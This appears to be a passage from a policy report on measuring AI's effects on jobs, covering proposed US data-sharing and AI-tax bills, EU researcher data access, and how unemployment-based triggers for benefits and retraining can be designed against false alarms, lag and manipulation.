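On 30 April, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476), which would create a legal framework for voluntary data sharing. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

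Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers could send the Labor Department totals showing how people use AI. The totals would cover broad tasks such as writing or coding, broken down by state or metropolitan area, by adult age range and over time. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission could go back two years. The department would combine the submissions in a public database and report to Congress every year.

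A lag of three months is reasonable, since the Quarterly Workforce Indicators take about three quarters to appear. The bill also calls for a working group on public employment data that combine age and occupation. Such data would help settle the dispute over young workers, regardless of what AI companies share.

The bill's protections for companies are broad enough to make the data much less useful. A company couldn't submit anything that its contracts or privacy promises forbid it to disclose. Contracts with business customers often contain such terms, so the database could hold plenty of data on consumer chats but little on use at work, which the bill is meant to measure.

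The department also couldn't attribute any figure to a particular company. Suppose two companies with equal traffic take part, and coding makes up 10 percent of one's conversations and 40 percent of the other's. Coding would then make up 25 percent of the conversations in the database. If the second company dropped out, the figure would fall to 10 percent even if nobody had changed how they used AI, and readers of the published data might not be able to tell why. With only two participants, each could also subtract its own figures from the total to learn its rival's. To prevent this, the department would have to withhold the total or make it less precise.

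Checking the figures would also be difficult. The bill gives the department no explicit power to inspect the underlying records, and it exempts submissions from freedom of information requests. It also forbids agencies from holding it against a company for not taking part. The department could ask a court for an order if it decided that a company had knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data, but the bill provides no fine.

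### Matching customers to official records

Totals by state and task can't show whether the businesses that use AI are hiring fewer people. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies tell statistical agencies which businesses buy their services, so the agencies can match those businesses to official records. Agencies already do something similar with the businesses named in patents.

An AI company might send the Census Bureau each business customer's name, address and monthly token use. The Bureau would find each business in its register, attach its employment records, and remove the name before analysts used the file. It could then publish, for example, how hiring changed at accounting firms that used AI heavily compared with similar firms that used little or none. The AI company would never see the employment records, and the public would see only results for groups of firms.

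Data from one provider would understate AI's effects. Suppose AI cuts a firm's hiring by 10 percent, and half of the firms missing from the provider's customer list use a rival's model. Hiring would fall by 10 percent at the listed firms and by an average of 5 percent at the others, so the comparison would show an effect of 5 points instead of 10. The Bureau would need customer lists from all the large providers. It would also need them from software companies that build AI into their products, or the bakery with the AI accounting program would count as a non-user.

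The Warner-Budd bill couldn't provide these lists, because it excludes any data that would identify an employer. Matching would need separate agreements under the confidentiality laws that govern official statistics, and AI companies might have to change their customer contracts first. Matching is still the most valuable of the voluntary proposals, because it connects AI use to an outcome.

### Agreeing on what to count

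Even complete data from every provider would be hard to combine if each company defined "work" or "automation" differently. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt list the lack of agreed standards among the main obstacles to sharing data. They want companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on norms, possibly as formal technical standards, and they want governments to plan national systems for monitoring AI after release.

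Their suggestions for what companies might report include use by place, industry and purpose, and total chat time. Chat time has the same weakness as Anthropic's agent hours, because a faster model can lower it while doing the same work. A useful standard would require each company to state:

- whether it counts people, conversations or single requests;
- how it defines work and automation;
- which version of its classifier it used, and how often that version is wrong;
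- when it collected the sample, and what share of its traffic it left out;
- the smallest group it publishes.

The Labor Department could begin with this list, since the Warner-Budd bill would have it recommend standard formats and categories within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The recommendations wouldn't be binding, but they would help readers distinguish a change in how people use AI from a change in how a company counts that use.

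### Europe's rule for large platforms

The EU already requires the largest social media platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and is studying a risk to society that the law covers. The regulator then sends the request to the company. The company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to meet the request.

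Under this procedure, the company doesn't select the projects, which addresses the main complaint about OpenAI's Exchange. The procedure also deals with trade secrets case by case, so a company can't use them to refuse every request.

It is less clear whether the rule covers chatbots. Nicholas noted in 2024 that a chatbot with enough users might count as a very large search engine, but that its conversations might count as private messages, which the rule excludes. Even if the rule doesn't cover chatbots, researchers could use it to study AI content on the platforms it does cover. Nicholas suggests that platforms tell researchers which posts show signs of being made with AI. That would help researchers measure the spread of deepfakes, but not what people ask chatbots in private.

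### What the White House audits will cover

Outside auditors may soon see more of the AI companies' internal records than any researcher does. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and dates in January for setting standards for their controls and for board reviews.

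These audits probably won't cover usage data. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems. An auditor with that brief would check whether a company can contain and control its models, but would have no reason to check what share of chats are about work unless the January standards required it.

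Adding such a check would take little effort. In the earlier example, a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time gave a work share of 18 percent when the true share was 10 percent. An auditor who checked 1,000 randomly chosen work chats and 1,000 personal ones could correct that figure to within about two percentage points. The auditor could work on the company's premises and publish only the error rates, so no chats would leave the company.

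### Voluntary or compulsory access

When companies share data voluntarily, the people who understand the records are willing to explain them. Anthropic's staff know when they changed a classifier, and Google's know which products a sample left out. A company that shares reluctantly can send accurate tables that outsiders can't interpret. Voluntary agreements are also quicker to make than laws, and easier to revise when agents replace chats or a new product makes the old categories useless.

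Forcing companies to share data could also make the data worse, because companies might offer more customers immediate deletion to have less to hand over. A government with the power to demand conversations for research might later want them for policing or immigration enforcement. Users have good reason to fear such uses, and no statistical benefit would justify them.

One argument for legally requiring companies to share data is that voluntary data are most likely to be missing where they matter most. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, or whose customers are cutting jobs, has more to lose by sharing than its rivals do. A legal requirement would keep companies from withdrawing their figures when it suited them. It would also remove the disadvantage of going first, because every competitor would have to disclose the same figures. As a precedent outside technology, Nicholas notes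 that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to share clinical trial data with researchers, without major risks to patients' privacy.

There are convincing arguments for making AI companies report usage totals, but also for not making them hand over conversations. A law could require every AI provider above a certain size to report its number of users and its volume of use by broad task, industry and state. The provider would also report how much use it can't classify because it deletes the text. An independent auditor would check the figures, which would be listed under the provider's name. The largest providers already calculate much of this for their own reports. Researchers who need to read conversations would still have to ask the users for them, or work in a secure centre on records that the company had agreed to provide.

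## Using the measurements to decide in time

Even complete and accurate figures on AI use are of little help if officials act on them two years late. Part of the delay comes from collecting and publishing the data, and the rest from arguing about what a figure means and who should respond to it. A government can shorten that argument by deciding in advance what it will do if a figure crosses a set threshold, as the United States has done with some unemployment benefits since 1970.

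### How long it takes to act

Suppose many firms start using AI for their invoices in the same week. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) would record the change in its next round, and the Census Bureau would publish the result within a month. An analyst would want a second round to confirm it. An official who already had the money and the authority might then act within two months.

The table compares this with the 2023 round of the Annual Business Survey, for firms that started using AI at the end of 2022. The times for interpretation and decision are assumptions and are the same for both surveys.

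| Step | BTOS | Annual Business Survey |
|---|---|---|
| From the change to the firms' answers | Half a month | About 6 months |
| From the answers to publication | Half a month | About 16 months |
| Interpretation | 1 month | 1 month |
| Decision | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 4 months | 25 months |

In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most capable models. Anthropic followed it with Sonnet 4 in May and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so a new version came out roughly every four months. At that pace, a decision based on the BTOS would be one version behind, and one based on the Annual Business Survey would be six behind. These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because firms take time to adopt each new model.

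With the BTOS, the fast survey, three of the four months come after publication, so publishing faster would save at most one month. The survey's speed matters even less if the response needs a new law. Senators Hawley and Warner introduced their bill on reporting AI layoffs in November 2025, and 13 months later Congress still hadn't passed it. A decision that took that long would raise the BTOS total from four months to at least 15.

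Money can also arrive late after a decision. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems couldn't handle the number of claims and took months to put emergency extensions into effect.

### Writing a trigger in advance

A trigger is a rule that ties a published figure to an action. It has to specify the indicator, the threshold, who acts and what they do. Suppose a state labour department worries that AI will cost bookkeepers their jobs. It could write this:

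| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | New unemployment claims from bookkeeping clerks each month |
| Threshold | 25 percent above the average for the same month in 2023 to 2025, two months in a row |
| Who acts | The head of the state's retraining programme |
| Action | Open 500 course places within 30 days, with money the legislature has already set aside |
| When it ends | After six months in a row below the threshold |
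| Review | Every year, and whenever the data source changes |

States could use this indicator now because benefit claims record occupation, though it would miss graduates who never got a first job. The rule also applies whether or not AI caused the claims. That hardly matters for a retraining programme, since an unemployed bookkeeper needs new work in either case.

A rule that ties action to a measurement has to specify in advance which figures count. A Senate bill on unemployment benefits, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would extend benefits in a state when its seasonally adjusted unemployment rate averages at least 5.5 percent over three months. The bill uses the latest three months "for which data for all States are published" by the end of the week in question, so nobody could delay the benefits by waiting for a revised figure.

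A trigger should also specify what happens when the survey changes. If a government had promised to act once 15 percent of firms used AI, the Census Bureau's new question in November 2025 would have triggered the response, because the broader wording alone raised the measured rate past 15 percent. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to plan for replacing the indicator as well as adjusting the threshold.

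Brookings suggests that its proposed index of AI use could serve as an early warning. If use surged in legal services or graphic design, officials could expand retraining in the affected regions before jobs disappeared. This could save months, but heavy use may also mean that AI is helping people do more work, or only that a new model writes longer answers. A surge is therefore a better reason to investigate than to spend money. Brookings also proposes using the index to plan electricity supply. A surge is a better guide there, because data centres need power whatever effect AI has on jobs.

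### The false-alarm problem

Survey results vary by chance, so any rule will sometimes fire when nothing has changed. Suppose a rule fires when a reading is at least two standard errors above normal. Chance alone produces a reading that high about 2.3 percent of the time. With 26 independent readings a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁶ ≈ 0.45.

A government using this rule would get a false alarm in nearly half of all years. If the rule instead requires two high readings in a row, the probability that any one pair triggers a false alarm is 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.0005. A year has 25 such pairs, so the probability of a false alarm in a given year falls to about 1 percent.

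When the real change is large, requiring a second reading delays the decision by only two weeks. The delay is longer when the change is close to the threshold, because about half of the readings then fall below it by chance, and each of those restarts the count.

| Size of the real change | Average wait, one reading | Average wait, two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
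| 3 standard errors | 2.4 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 4 standard errors | 2 weeks | 4.1 weeks |

False alarms become more likely again when a government watches many figures at once. If it applies the two-in-a-row rule to 20 industries, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is about 23 percent. A second reading also doesn't protect against errors that last. If a change of wording raises one reading, it raises every later one too, and two overlapping three-month averages share most of their data, so the second adds little information.

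The opposite mistake is to miss a real change. Employ America, which studies recession indicators, points out that people usually design these rules to avoid false alarms. Some risk of recession therefore remains even when a rule hasn't signalled one, so they are more useful for responding to a recession than for preventing it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the same trade-off for AI, where overreacting could waste resources and preparing too little could leave workers without support.

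A government can set different thresholds for different actions. It could have analysts investigate after a single high reading, since a false alarm would take up only a few days of their time. It could release money after two high readings, or after a second source, such as payroll data, showed the same change.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a well-known rule for detecting recessions. It signals one when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. Sahm wanted the rule to trigger stimulus payments automatically, according to a post quoted in *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024). The official body that dates recessions can take months or years to announce one, which is too late to help people who have lost their jobs.

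The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* finds that the rule fired by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It also fired in November 1976, when there was no recession. It fired again in July 2024, with a reading of 0.53. Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's warning that this signal might be different, because immigration and people returning to the workforce can raise unemployment without a collapse in demand. The blog atpercent notes that no recession followed and the economy grew by 2.5 percent that year.

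A rule can therefore work for decades and then fail because unemployment starts to rise for a different reason. The Sahm rule could also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real loss of jobs caused by AI. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in exposed occupations equals about 0.9 percent of all jobs in their sample, and it took 43 months to develop. Even if all of those missing workers had been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is half the rise the rule requires.

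### How automatic benefits switch off too early

The federal Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed people 13 to 20 more weeks of support when unemployment in their state is high. By default it uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers. The rate over 13 weeks must be above 5 percent and at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years (People's Policy Project, 2021).

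The comparison with earlier years can end the extra benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's insured rate jumps from 2 to 6 percent and stays there. In the first year it is 300 percent of the earlier average, and in the second year it is 150 percent, because the average has risen to 4. By the third year the average is also 6, so the rate is 100 percent of it and the extra benefits stop.

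The insured rate can also fall because people who are still unemployed use up their regular benefits and drop out of the count. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows how far the insured rate can diverge from the total unemployment rate. Arizona's extended benefits ended on 12 December 2020, when its insured rate was 4.16 percent and its total unemployment rate was 7.4 percent. The insured rate was more than five times its level in earlier years but below the 5 percent threshold.

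NELP (2009), a workers' rights group, considered the triggers so restrictive that states rarely qualified. A bill summarised by Sen. Bennet's office (2025) would drop the comparison with earlier years and count people on extended benefits in the insured rate. It would also let states start a new period of extended benefits without waiting at least 13 weeks, as they must now.

These flaws would matter more with AI than in an ordinary recession. If AI permanently reduced the demand for bookkeepers, a rule that compares this year's unemployment with the last two years' would classify theirs as normal by the third year. A fixed baseline, like the one in the state example, avoids this problem, though someone has to update it eventually.

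### Proposals to tie support to AI's effects

Several proposals from 2026 would make help for workers grow automatically. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill with a different trigger (Axios, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* and Anthropic's framework also propose support that expands as conditions worsen.

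| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Unemployment of 8.5 percent | Up to 52 weeks of benefits, instead of the usual 26 |
| Schatz | Unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters | Agencies must put employment first in grants, loans and regulation |
| Casar | Unemployment above 5 percent | A higher tax on AI companies, which pays for more public jobs |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 10 percent | Longer benefits, more retraining and limits on the pace of displacement |
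| OpenAI | AI disruption above "defined thresholds" | Cash, training and wage insurance |

Wyden's threshold matches the top step of a schedule that economists have simulated. MIT News reports that in their model, benefits lasted 13 weeks longer once a state's unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, 26 weeks longer at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. A schedule like this limits the damage from a slightly wrong threshold, because a state just below one step still gets the previous step's support.

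Casar's bill starts with a tax of 2 percent of the value of the tokens a company processes or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is larger (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates depend on an unemployment measure called U-4, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. U-4 also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them, so it captures some job losses that the usual rate misses.

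Every trigger in the table except OpenAI's uses general unemployment, so it would fire whatever the cause of the job losses. These triggers would respond late to job losses from AI, since thousands of bookkeepers could lose their jobs without moving the national rate. But nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular person's job loss, and GovAI doubts that anyone can attribute layoffs to AI reliably. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's idea of special help for workers in disrupted industries. It compares the idea to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for people who lost work to imports. That programme's strict eligibility rules kept many people from getting help.

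The most sensible combination is to base cash benefits on general unemployment and use figures for particular occupations to start investigations and open training places. An error in the occupational data would then leave some training places unfilled, but no family would lose its income because an official had misjudged the cause of a layoff.

Longer benefits may still be the wrong remedy for a lasting change. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that unemployment insurance is designed to replace income temporarily, not to carry workers through a major shift between industries. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Unemployment figures also leave out some losses, since a bookkeeper who takes a job at half the pay no longer counts as unemployed. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch wages, workforce participation and labour's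 share of national income.

### What the data have changed so far

Regulators can't rely on incident data unless companies are penalized for leaving things out. For example, in September 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay the road safety regulator NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on a 2023 crash had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian.

The AI Incident Database has influenced how organisations describe incidents through its effect on the OECD's work, but this does not by itself make a product safer. Stein and colleagues find that monitoring in other industries works better when it leads directly to action. The US Food and Drug Administration can add a warning to a drug's label or remove the drug from the market. In healthcare, incident reports help most when hospitals link them to standard corrective steps. The EU AI Act will create such a link for high-risk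 systems by giving authorities seven days to take measures after a report.

In employment policy, Congress has mostly responded to uncertain data by asking for more data. GovAI counted six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, aimed mainly at better data and training. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reports that experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the biggest change might be in people's tasks rather than mass unemployment. Two senators used the occasion to press for AI questions on federal surveys.

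In January 2025, OnLabor reports, New York's governor told the state's labour department to add a checkbox to the notices that employers file before large layoffs, to show whether AI was a cause. A ticked box doesn't entitle workers to anything extra. The state could respond to one with an early visit from retraining staff, for example, though employers might then have a new reason to tick the box or leave it blank.

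### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

People who want evidence before regulating can point to wrong predictions, such as those about offshoring and about cheating with ChatGPT. A rule based on a mistaken forecast imposes burdens immediately, and the agencies and companies that adapt to it may resist its removal.

Others reply that some harms spread too fast for this, or can't be undone. A harm that doubles every four months doubles once during the delay calculated for the BTOS, and grows about 76-fold during the 25 months needed to act on the slower survey. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for some 30 countries, called the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Early action may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society exposed to a risk that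 appears suddenly.

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail, as well as observed harm. They note that powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, though experts disagree about how likely this is. Early choices about a technology can also be hard to reverse, as happened with the internet. Badly chosen rules adopted in haste can become entrenched in the same way.

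This argument is strongest for harms such as a cyberattack on a power grid, where a single event could be a disaster before anyone had collected a series of 26 readings. For such harms, governments need indicators that come before the harm, such as near misses and test results. The argument doesn't apply as easily to jobs, which the California report explicitly leaves out. Job losses usually build up over months, and a government can measure them and compensate people afterwards, though some careers never recover.

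Much of the disagreement about jobs disappears if the early action would be worthwhile even if AI never caused widespread job loss. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* accepts that AI hasn't yet caused such losses, but recommends repairing unemployment insurance now. Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980, so the case for them doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. The same is true of replacing a state's old benefits software.

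A trigger also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy, because an expensive response happens only if the harm does. Supporters of Casar's bill make this argument. The computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax would raise little money if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. But the tax applies to AI sales even when unemployment is low, so it could still raise a lot if AI companies sell a great deal without replacing many workers. A tax that started at zero and rose only with unemployment would fit the argument better, but it would leave the jobs programme without money at the start of a crisis.

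### Gaming, political pressure and smaller budgets

Once a figure triggers a tax or a rule, the people who supply the figure have a reason to change it. Suppose a government applied stricter rules to any AI provider whose automated share of use exceeded 40 percent. A provider at 42 percent could lower its share without falsifying any records by switching to a classifier that labels more conversations as augmentation. The remedy, as with any change of classifier, is to label the same sample with both classifiers and publish both results.

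Casar's bill also guards against manipulation by calculating the tax in two ways and charging the larger amount. A company that lowered the stated value of its tokens would still owe tax on its revenue. The same principle works for triggers, because manipulating a provider's usage records isn't enough if the rule also uses payroll data that the provider doesn't control.

Politicians are more tempted to put pressure on a statistical agency when the difference between 5.4 and 5.5 percent decides whether the government spends billions. The 2025 dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed that the risk is real. Publishing methods and release dates in advance gives an agency some protection. A law that creates such a trigger could also require the agency to run the old and new methods side by side for a year before any change affects payments.

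Independent interpretation would also help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposes a small committee of economists to analyse combined data on AI use, pay and hiring, and report regularly to the Labor Department, Congress and the public. Because the same people would examine each release, interpretation could take less than the month allowed in the earlier calculation. But the committee would be voluntary, and a department that disliked its conclusions could stop sending it data. Fixed terms for members and a legal right to the data would make the committee harder to silence.

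Budget cuts can weaken a trigger even if no one manipulates the figures. In the earlier example, 25,000 firms answered a survey and the standard error was 0.24 percentage points. If a cut halved the sample, the standard error would rise to 0.34 points, and a threshold of two standard errors would rise from about 0.5 to 0.7 points. The rule would then usually miss a 0.6-point rise that it would probably have caught before.

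Anthropic's framework calls for more investment in statistical agencies and lasting funding for AI surveys. It also calls for AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and the effects on workers. Company data can't replace the surveys, though. Congress could protect the surveys by including funding for them in the law that creates the trigger, for as long as the trigger lasts.

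That law should also specify what happens when a figure is missing. The 2025 government shutdown stopped the BTOS for six weeks, or three readings. Counting missing readings as normal would have reset the trigger's count, so a safer rule is to keep any support already in place until the next figure comes out.
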